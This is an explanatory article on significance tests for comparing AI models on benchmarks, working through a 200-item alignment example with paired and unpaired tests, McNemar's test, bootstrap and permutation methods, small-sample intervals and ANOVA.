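# Significance tests for comparing AI systems on benchmarks, and what a non-significant difference shows

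## What a benchmark score estimates and what a significance test asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks for comparing AI models. Evaluators score each model's answers, average the scores and usually rank the models by their averages. A statistical significance test is a way to judge whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance would ordinarily produce. Other experimental sciences use these tests routinely, but AI research has been slow to adopt them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that work on model evaluations had largely ignored what those sciences know about planning and analyzing experiments.

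Researchers call the gap between two models' scores non-significant when it falls short of the test's threshold. That result alone is usually not enough to show that the two models perform alike, though readers often conclude that they do.

### The data and the score

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each scored answer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the open-source analysis package evalstats, gives a convenient layout with columns for the item, the condition under comparison (here, the model) and the score, plus one for the run if the evaluators ran the benchmark more than once. An item is one question, prompt or task. A response is one model's scored answer to one item, and a model may give several responses to the same item. A model's benchmark score is its average score over items. If there are several responses per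 item, the evaluators average those first.

Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer the same 200 alignment questions once. The questions check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to deceive a user, and each response either passes or fails. The results fall into four groups:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 150 | 18 | 168 |
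| A fails | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Model A passes 168 of the 200 items (84%) and model B passes 160 (80%). The models agree on 172 items, so the gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the 28 discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails. A alone passes 18 of these and B alone passes 10, a difference of 8 items out of 200.

A report that gave only "84%" and "80%" would omit this information. The same two scores could come from as few as 8 discordant items (A passes everything B passes, plus 8 more) or as many as 72 (A alone passes 40, B alone passes 32). These cases do not give equally strong evidence that A is better, so a reader with only the two averages cannot run the most informative test.

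### Two sources of chance and two targets

If the evaluators started again, the scores would probably change, because they might pick different items and the models might answer the same items differently. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds hardware and the test environment as causes of variation, and criticizes evaluation pipelines that treat a model as a deterministic function.

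Miller writes the score on item i as a sum:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average that the model would reach if it answered the item endlessly, and ε_i is the luck of the particular response. If A passes some item in 70% of attempts, then x_i is 0.7, and a single response scores either 1 (luck of +0.3) or 0 (luck of −0.7). If the evaluators drew n items independently from a large population and collected K responses to each, the variance of the benchmark score, which is the squared measure of its spread, is

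Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) is the variance of the model's expected score across items. E[σ²] is the variance of its score across repeated responses to the same item, averaged over items. Sampling more responses per item reduces only the second term's contribution to the variance of the benchmark score, while adding items reduces the contributions of both.

Whether the first term, Var(x), counts as error depends on what the evaluators want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's introduction to its February 2026 report, distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so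 Var(x) drops out and only the random variation in the model's responses remains.

The two targets can differ a great deal in precision. Miller works through a hypothetical pass/fail benchmark on which a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which makes Var(x) equal to 1/12 and E[σ²] equal to 1/6. With 200 such items, the typical error of the score (its standard error, in percentage points) works out as follows:

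| Responses per item | Error for benchmark accuracy | Error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

After 100 responses per item, the evaluators know the model's score on these 200 items to within a fraction of a point. Their estimate of how it would do on other items of the same kind is hardly more precise than it was after 10 responses per item, and more responses would never bring its error below about 2.0 points. In the extreme case where A gave the same answers on every run and passed 168 items, a single run would establish its benchmark accuracy as exactly 84%, but its generalized accuracy would remain uncertain by about 2.6 points.

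In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. Using a regression model to separate two kinds of variation, NIST found that the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at each penguin question than at each fallacies question, but that their performance varied more from question to question on the penguin task. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of a generalized accuracy estimate more on the fallacies task than on the penguin task, where an evaluator would do better to write new questions.

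Two evaluators can analyze the same data correctly and still disagree about whether two models differ significantly. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the interval for generalized accuracy also has to account for the choice of items.

Sources disagree somewhat about which target should take priority. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, treats the average over all possible questions as the real target, since that average reflects the underlying skill. NIST lets the evaluator choose and asks only that the evaluator state the choice. The generalized target is the natural one for a claim such as "A is better aligned than B", because people who make that claim mean it to apply beyond 200 particular prompts. A buyer who has written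 a fixed acceptance test and cares only about results on that test needs just benchmark accuracy.

Using a benchmark score to estimate performance on a wider population of items assumes that the benchmark's items are a random sample of that population, which they seldom are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 7.0% chose their items purely by random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data, and a further 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. A standard error accounts for chance variation in a random draw of items but not for bias in how they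 were chosen, so a larger benchmark with the same bias would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the typical distance, due to sampling, between an estimated score and its true value. For pass/fail items with one response each, Miller gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed score and n the number of items. For A this is √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 percentage points. For B it is √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or 2.8 points.

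A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. It is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 78.9% to 89.1% for A and 74.5% to 85.5% for B. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent scores approximately follow. If the scores are not independent, for example because several items concern the same passage of text, the interval is usually too narrow.

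These intervals are for generalized accuracy. With a single response per item, the formula includes both sources of chance, and NIST finds that the resulting intervals are wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The 200 responses from A can't be used to narrow them, because one pass on an item could come from a model that always passes it or from one that passes it half the time. An evaluator who wants the tighter interval needs repeated responses to each item.

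The intervals for A and B overlap, but the difference between their scores may still be significant. That difference has its own standard error, which depends on how often the models disagree if both have answered the same items.

### The null hypothesis, the p-value and the two errors

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the compared models have the same true score. The meaning of "true score" depends on the target. If the target is generalized accuracy, the null hypothesis for the example is that A and B would have the same average score over the whole population of alignment questions like these 200. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the null hypothesis is that they have the same expected score on these 200. The second hypothesis needs no test if both models always give the same answer to the same question, because their observed scores are then their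 expected scores, which differ by 4 points.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, it is the probability that two equally good models would score at least 4 points apart, in either direction, through chance variation in the items and responses. Researchers fix a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and call the difference significant if the p-value falls below it. The standard tests on the example's counts give p-values above 0.1, so the difference between A and B is non-significant.

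A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, is a significant result for two models whose true scores are equal. A threshold of 0.05 is meant to hold the rate of false positives at 5%. A false negative, or type II error, is a non-significant result for two models whose true scores differ. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. If A's true lead over B were exactly 4 points, and the models disagreed on 14% of items as they do here, a comparison on 200 items would be significant only about one time in three. Anthropic says that small differences will likely go undetected on benchmarks with few questions.

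The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal. It is calculated on the assumption that they are equal, so it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. Calculating that probability from the test result would also require knowing how common equal pairs were before testing. Suppose 1,000 comparisons have the example's power, and the models are exactly equal in half of them and 4 points apart in the rest. About 475 of the equal pairs and 335 of the unequal pairs would give a non-significant result, so 59% of the non-significant results would come from equal pairs. If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs were equal, that share would fall to 14%, even with the same test and threshold.

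### How often benchmark papers and model releases report uncertainty

In the best available count for the research literature, Bean and colleagues report that 16.0% of the language model benchmarks they reviewed, or about 71 of 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these by keyword, by an automated screen and by hand to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded the articles.

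That category includes articles with error bars but no test, so the share that ran a significance test may well be lower. The coding was also imperfect. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the articles, agreement across the categorical questions was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Neither point changes the broad finding that most benchmark papers compared models without any estimate of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that the figure does not imply that all reported differences are noise, only that many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim would need.

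The review left out benchmarks that industry labs published without formal peer review, and the evidence on developers' own releases is older and based more on impressions. In November 2024 Miller, who works at Anthropic, described an industry practice of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily testing it for significance. He named one notable exception, the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which gave confidence intervals on a number of benchmarks, but he thought these intervals were probably inaccurate too. The report did not account for the grouping of questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks, which made some intervals too narrow, and it applied the pass/fail formula to scores that allow partial credit, which made others too wide.

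Some more recent evaluations do better at reporting uncertainty. NIST (2026) plotted 95% confidence intervals in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give on privacy, safety and security, reports p-values for all its comparisons. It also reprints a checklist for authors, which covers whether a paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for its main claims, and whether its error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. Readers often confuse the two. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores scatter and does not shrink as the benchmark grows. A reader who mistook one for the other on a 200-item benchmark would misjudge the precision of the average by a factor of about 14.

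### NIST's draft guidance

The most prominent official attempt to standardize these habits is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

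On that last part, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft in more detail. The draft names the same two additive sources of variation as Miller: the random sampling of a model's responses and the hypothetical sampling of items. It warns that prompt format and conditions in the test environment may shift results in ways the statistical analysis does not capture. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside the averages, which would let outsiders recover the four counts behind a pair of scores like A's and B's.

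The draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers argue that several runs should be a basic requirement. They reason that two models with identical accuracy can fail in quite different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can find and fix, the other on different tasks each time. Their own study used five runs per task. The argument is strong for anyone who cares about reliability, but weaker for a plain comparison of generalized accuracy, because spending a fixed budget on new items generally reduces uncertainty more than spending it on repeats, if new items cost about the same.

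NIST does not appear to have finalized the document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the initial public draft in July 2026. The Network is a group of government bodies that includes the United States. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. According to the Network's guide, the number of items affects statistical power, which evaluators can assess through a power analysis, but the guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes evaluations of models' tendencies, as opposed to their capabilities, and most alignment questions are about tendencies.

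## Testing the difference between two models

Several standard tests apply to a gap like the 4 points between A and B, and on the same data they give p-values from 0.13 to 0.36. The p-value depends partly on how each test approximates chance, but mostly on whether the test accounts for both models having answered the same 200 items.

### Unpaired tests

The simplest test needs only the two scores and their standard errors. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

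SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the example, this is √(2.59² + 2.83²), or 3.8 percentage points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.04. A value drawn from a standard normal distribution is at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 30% of the time, so p is about 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +11.5 points.

A t-test compares the same ratio with the t-distribution, which has heavier tails to account for estimating the standard error from the data. The change is negligible with 200 items, but in a paired comparison with 15 items, the ratio would have to pass 2.14 instead of 1.96 to reach significance.

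Both tests assume that the items are independent draws and that there are enough of them for the average to be roughly normally distributed. The unpaired versions also assume that A's scores are unrelated to B's. That is wrong here because both models answered the same items, and B is more likely than average to get an item wrong if A did. The assumption would be reasonable if each model had answered its own random sample of items.

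Fisher's exact test uses the same totals without the normal approximation. It treats the total of 72 failures among the 400 responses as fixed. If those failures were divided at random between two groups of 200 responses, the split would be at least as uneven as 32 to 40 about 36% of the time. The test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the threshold for any number of items, but it misses more real differences as a result. It also treats the 400 responses as unrelated, so it is no better suited to shared items than the unpaired z-test.

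Evaluators often have to use an unpaired test because developers publish only total scores. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing evaluations, which includes unpaired methods for this situation. When the models tend to fail on the same items, the unpaired standard error is too large, so the test is more likely to miss real differences than a paired test would be.

### Paired tests and why pairing helps

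If the item-level results are available, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item. In the example the difference is +1 on the 18 items that only A passes, −1 on the 10 that only B passes, and 0 on the remaining 172. A paired t-test treats these 200 differences as a single sample and tests whether their true average is zero. The standard error is

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n)

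where d is the difference on one item. Var(d) is 0.138 here, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points, a ratio of 1.52 and a p-value of about 0.13. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +9.2 points. The estimated difference is still 4 points, but the interval is about a third narrower than the unpaired one.

The gain comes from the covariance of the two models' scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together across items:

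Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

If the models passed items independently, the share of items that both pass would be about 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2%. The actual share is 75%. The excess of 0.078 is the covariance, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.294 to 0.294 − 2 × 0.078 = 0.138. An unpaired comparison would need about 425 items per model to match the precision of the paired one.

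An item's difficulty affects both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. Pairing reduces only the variation due to the choice of items, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise. Miller's derivation gives the same result because the random variation in A's response to an item is unrelated to that in B's, so only the models' expected scores can covary.

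Real models agree enough for pairing to matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 pairwise comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks. An unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). Miller describes the reduction as free because it needs no new responses, only the item-level results.

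The paired t-test also works for graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5. A common alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals for items favoring A and items favoring B. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, recommends it for ordinal ratings and for differences that are far from normally distributed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that both tests controlled false positives and kept good power in simulations with fewer than 100 items, and it chose Wilcoxon because it was slightly more cautious on small sets.

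### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) is the standard paired test for pass/fail items. Let b be the number of items that only model A passes and c the number that only model B passes. Under the null hypothesis, an item that only one model passes is equally likely to favor either model, so b has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the exact version of the test, which computes the p-value from this distribution.

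The example has 28 tosses and 18 heads. The probability of 18 or more heads is 9.2%, and the probability of 10 or fewer is the same, so the exact p-value is 0.185.

The 172 concordant items drop out of McNemar's test because each adds zero to the difference between the models. Adding more of them would shrink the gap in accuracy without changing the p-value. An 18 to 10 split of the discordant items is a lead of 4 points on 200 items but 0.4 points on 2,000. Reports should therefore give the difference and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

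The exact p-value varies widely across the splits that could lie behind scores of 84% and 80%:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Unpaired p | Paired standard error (points) | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.6 | 0.185 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.41 |

In the bottom row, the models succeed on different items slightly more often than they would by chance. The covariance is negative, so the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired 3.8. This is uncommon with language models, but the paired standard error is still the correct one.

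McNemar's test has several versions. The large-sample version computes (b − c)²/(b + c) and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared z-score. This gives 64/28 = 2.29 and a p-value of 0.131. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring. With this correction, the statistic is 49/28 = 1.75 and the p-value is 0.186, almost the same as the exact test's. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.136.

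The exact test is conservative because b can take only whole-number values. With 28 discordant items, a split of 19 to 9 gives p = 0.087 and a split of 20 to 8 gives p = 0.036. No split gives a p-value between these, so a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Kotawala simulated the chi-squared, continuity-corrected, exact and mid-p versions, together with a bootstrap test, on 500 items. All five had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the true difference was large enough for a theoretical power of 80%, median power was 79% for the chi-squared, mid-p and bootstrap tests and 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends mid-p for sets of fewer than 100 items.

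The choice of version can change whether a difference is significant, but only when the p-value is near the threshold. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items, Kotawala found that Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 from the chi-squared version and 0.054 from the exact one. Software can make this choice without the user noticing. *evalci* switches from the exact test to the corrected chi-squared test at 25 discordant items, while Mitra's framework switches to a chi-squared approximation at 10. Evaluators who choose the version before seeing the data can't choose it for the result it gives.

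*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 questions that require an AI agent to look up facts and calculate with them, reports McNemar p-values for differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6% (p < 0.001). Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, and its difference from Opus had a p-value of 0.243. An unpaired test on those two scores would give roughly 0.6, so pairing provided much stronger evidence of a difference, though not enough for significance.

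McNemar's test was a standard recommendation well before language models. Dietterich (1998) recommended it for comparing learning algorithms that are impractical to train more than once. Kotawala notes that Dror and colleagues (2018) included it for paired pass/fail results in their survey of significance tests for language processing.

### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Some metrics, such as the F1 score, are not averages of per-item scores. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. For such metrics, an evaluator can test the difference between two models with repeated computation instead of a formula.

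A paired permutation test simulates the null hypothesis directly. If the models are interchangeable, swapping their results on any item should make no systematic difference:

1. Calculate the observed difference. In the example A leads by 8 items.
2. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, give A's score to B and B's score to A.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat the two steps above many times, for instance 10,000.
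5. Take as the p-value the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

Swapping two equal scores changes nothing, so with pass/fail items only the 28 discordant items, which one model passed and the other failed, affect the result. The procedure then becomes the exact McNemar test, and the p-value approaches 0.185 as the number of repetitions grows. With up to 12 items, *evalci* tries every combination of swaps (at most 4,096) instead of choosing swaps at random.

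A permutation test's p-value is not zero even when no random permutation produces a difference as large as the observed one. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compared classifiers on 900 Reddit comments, sets the minimum p-value at 1 divided by the number of permutations, or 0.0001. It also ran a Wilcoxon test on five scores per model, one for each fifth of the data. With only five pairs, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one model wins all five. Permutation tests are limited in the same way. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found its permutation test mildly conservative in its smallest samples and attributed this to having only five variants of each prompt, which allowed few distinct p-values.

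The bootstrap estimates how much the difference would vary if the evaluators had drawn other items:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between A and B on this new set, keeping each item's two scores together.
3. Repeat, typically 1,000 times or more.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

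For the example, this gives roughly −1 to +9 points, close to the paired t interval. Keeping the scores together is essential, because drawing separate sets of items for A and B would widen the interval to about the unpaired one. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) preserves the pairing by applying the same 1,000 draws to every method it compares.

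That paper also reports one-sided p-values in the direction of whichever method scored higher. A one-sided test counts only differences in one direction, which halves the p-value. This is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction in advance, but choosing it after seeing the scores raises the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 10%.

*evalci* computes a bootstrap p-value by subtracting the observed average difference from every item's difference and then resampling. The subtraction makes the average zero, as the null hypothesis requires. For A and B, the p-value would be about 0.15.

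A permutation test is preferable for testing whether there is any difference, especially on a small set, because its false-positive rate does not depend on a normal approximation. But for graded scores, it assumes that the models are interchangeable on each item, a stronger condition than equal averages. The bootstrap is preferable when the evaluator wants an interval for a complicated metric. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages on large benchmarks, where the formula gives the same answer with less work.

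The bootstrap can mislead on small benchmarks. If two models agreed on all of 20 items, every resample would show a difference of zero, and the interval would be a single point. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that no bootstrap method it tried reached 95% coverage for paired pass/fail data, even with 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. This is compatible with Kotawala's good results for the bootstrap, which came from 500 items.

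*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants in transit kiosks, shows how a bootstrap interval narrows with more data. On 238 held-out cases, a small fine-tuned model beat its base version by 1.97 points, with an interval from −0.17 to +4.16. On the full set of 955 cases, it led by 1.72 points, with an interval from +0.72 to +2.74. The estimate changed little, but with four times as many cases the interval was about half as wide, and the difference became significant.

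### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, but error bars can overlap even when the difference is significant. The 95% intervals for A (78.9% to 89.1%) and B (74.5% to 85.5%) overlap by more than 6 points, and the difference is non-significant. If A instead passed everything B passes plus 8 more items, the scores and intervals would be the same, but the exact p-value would be 0.008.

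The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two standard errors, as if both scores were off by the full amount in opposite directions. Errors in two separate samples partly offset each other, so the unpaired formula adds the squares of the standard errors instead. With the example's standard errors, the difference would have to exceed 10.6 points for the intervals to separate, compared with 7.5 points for significance in an unpaired test and 5.2 in a paired test.

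When error bars show one standard error on each side instead of a 95% interval, readers can make the opposite mistake and take a non-significant difference for a significant one. Two equal bars of this kind that just touch correspond to an unpaired p-value of about 0.16, so the difference may not be significant even if there is a gap between the bars. Two equal 95% intervals that just touch correspond to about 0.006. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that most AI developers who plot error bars use standard-error bars, often without labeling them. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, which show the uncertainty of each score better, but neither kind of bar replaces an interval for the difference.

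### Miller's example of two models on three benchmarks

Miller illustrates the procedure with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and invented scores on three real benchmarks: MATH (mathematical reasoning), HumanEval (writing Python code) and MGSM (grade-school mathematics in several languages). One of his tables gives Dreadnought 87.7% on HumanEval and another gives 86.7%, but only 86.7% fits the stated difference of 3.1 points between the models.

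| Benchmark | Items | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought leads on HumanEval and MGSM by slightly more than Galleon leads on MATH, but in a paired analysis only Galleon's lead is significant. HumanEval has too few items to detect a difference of 3 points. MGSM has 2,500 items, but they are translations of 250 problems, so Miller uses a clustered standard error. If he had treated all the items as independent, the paired standard error would have been about 1.0 and Dreadnought's lead would have counted as significant.

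Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to favor Galleon, although a superficial reading suggests that Dreadnought is the better model overall. This conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the data support Galleon on MATH, but the other two intervals still include a Dreadnought lead of 6 or 7 points.

### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The z-test and the intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation when there are many independent scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should not rely on the CLT with fewer than a few hundred items. Many demanding benchmarks are that small because expert-written items are expensive. Bowyer et al. cite AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning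 competitions.

They tested the approximation on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. For a single model, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 sets in all. They repeated the experiment five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

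Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often on smaller sets. If true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a direct calculation gives coverage of about 50% with 3 items, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. Much of this undercoverage comes from perfect and zero scores, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true accuracy. With 10 items, these scores are 2 of the 11 equally likely results. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95% coverage.

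Two methods did well at all four sizes. One is the Wilson score interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy. It therefore always stays between 0% and 100%.

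The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S passes on n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

Suppose a model passes 42 of 43 items, or 97.7%. The normal approximation gives an interval from 93.2% to 102.2%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%, and the Bayesian interval from 88.0% to 99.4%. The normal interval's lower end is the more serious error, because an evaluator who relied on it would rule out a true failure rate of 10% even though the data are consistent with that rate. If the model passed all 43 items, the normal interval would be exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 91.8% to 100%.

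The evidence is stronger for Wilson than for the Bayesian method, because the main simulation drew true accuracies from the same even distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. In other simulations where that assumption was wrong, such as when models mostly do well, Bayesian coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

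Bowyer and colleagues ran similar simulations for two models. When the models' results were independent, intervals based on the normal approximation again contained the true difference less often than they should on small test sets, while intervals based on Fisher's exact test were wider than necessary. When the models answered the same items, every non-Bayesian method they tested did badly on small test sets, and they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

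*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* disputes that last recommendation. Its simulations include cases in which nearly all the discordant items favor one model. In those cases, the simpler Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian interval, which also got worse beyond about 125 items. The Bonett–Price method adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of items, then applies the usual paired formula. Its coverage was at least 90% in every case tested.

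Miller relies on normal approximations on the grounds that they are good enough for large benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute this. They argue, however, that the alternatives are as easy to apply and no worse on large benchmarks, and that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for a normal approximation. The number depends on the score, and it is much higher for scores near 0 or 100%.

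With 200 items and scores near 80%, the correction is small. The Wilson method moves A's interval from 78.9–89.1% to 78.3–88.4%, and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference is −1.3 to +9.2 points, compared with −1.2 to +9.2 from the paired t-test. Ignoring the pairing would have a much larger effect, widening the interval to −3.5 to +11.5 points.

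## Comparing several models with ANOVA and its alternatives

Benchmark reports often compare more than two models. Running a paired test on every pair takes 6 tests for four models and 45 for ten, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a single test of whether the models differ at all.

### One-way ANOVA

One-way ANOVA compares the variation between the models' average scores with the variation of individual scores around their own model's average. With k models and n responses from each, the test statistic is

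F = [n × Σ(model mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)] / (average variance within models)

The null hypothesis is that all k models have the same true mean. If so, the top and bottom of the ratio both reflect only chance, and F should be close to 1. A significant F is evidence that at least one model differs from the others, but it does not identify which.

Suppose four models each answer their own random sample of 10 alignment prompts, and a judge rates every response from 1 to 7. The mean ratings are 5.6, 5.2, 5.0 and 4.6, and the standard deviation within each model is 1.2. The overall mean is 5.1, and the squared deviations of the four means from it add up to 0.52. The numerator of F is 10 × 0.52/3 = 1.73 and the denominator is 1.2² = 1.44, so F = 1.20. The reference distribution has 3 and 36 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of models, and the 40 responses minus the 4 models).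 Four equally good models would produce an F at least this large about 32% of the time.

This non-significant result does not rule out large differences. The best and worst models are 1.0 point apart, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 2.1 for the difference. That interval is valid for a pair chosen in advance. Adjusting for the selection of the best and worst of four models widens it to about −0.4 to 2.4.

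The test also had low power. If the true means were equal to the observed means, the F test would be significant only 30% of the time with 10 responses per model. Reaching 80% power would take 32 responses per model, or 128 in all.

One-way ANOVA makes the same assumptions as an unpaired t-test, and also assumes that the variance of scores is the same for every model. With two models, the tests are equivalent because F is the square of t.

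### Repeated-measures ANOVA for shared items

Most benchmarks give every model the same items, which one-way ANOVA ignores. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model m on item i as

s_im = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_im

where μ is the overall mean, α_m is the model's advantage or disadvantage, δ_i is the easiness of the item for all the models, and γ_im is what remains. One-way ANOVA leaves δ_i in the bottom of the ratio, where it counts as noise. Repeated-measures ANOVA estimates it and takes it out, so the bottom contains only γ_im. With two models, this F is the square of the paired t statistic.

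If the four models in the ratings example had answered the same 10 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' ratings across prompts, half of the variance within models would come from the prompts. Removing that half would lower the denominator of F to 0.72 and double F to 2.41, with 3 and 27 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.09. Power would rise from 30% to 54%. A one-way test on the same ratings would still give F = 1.20 and p = 0.32.

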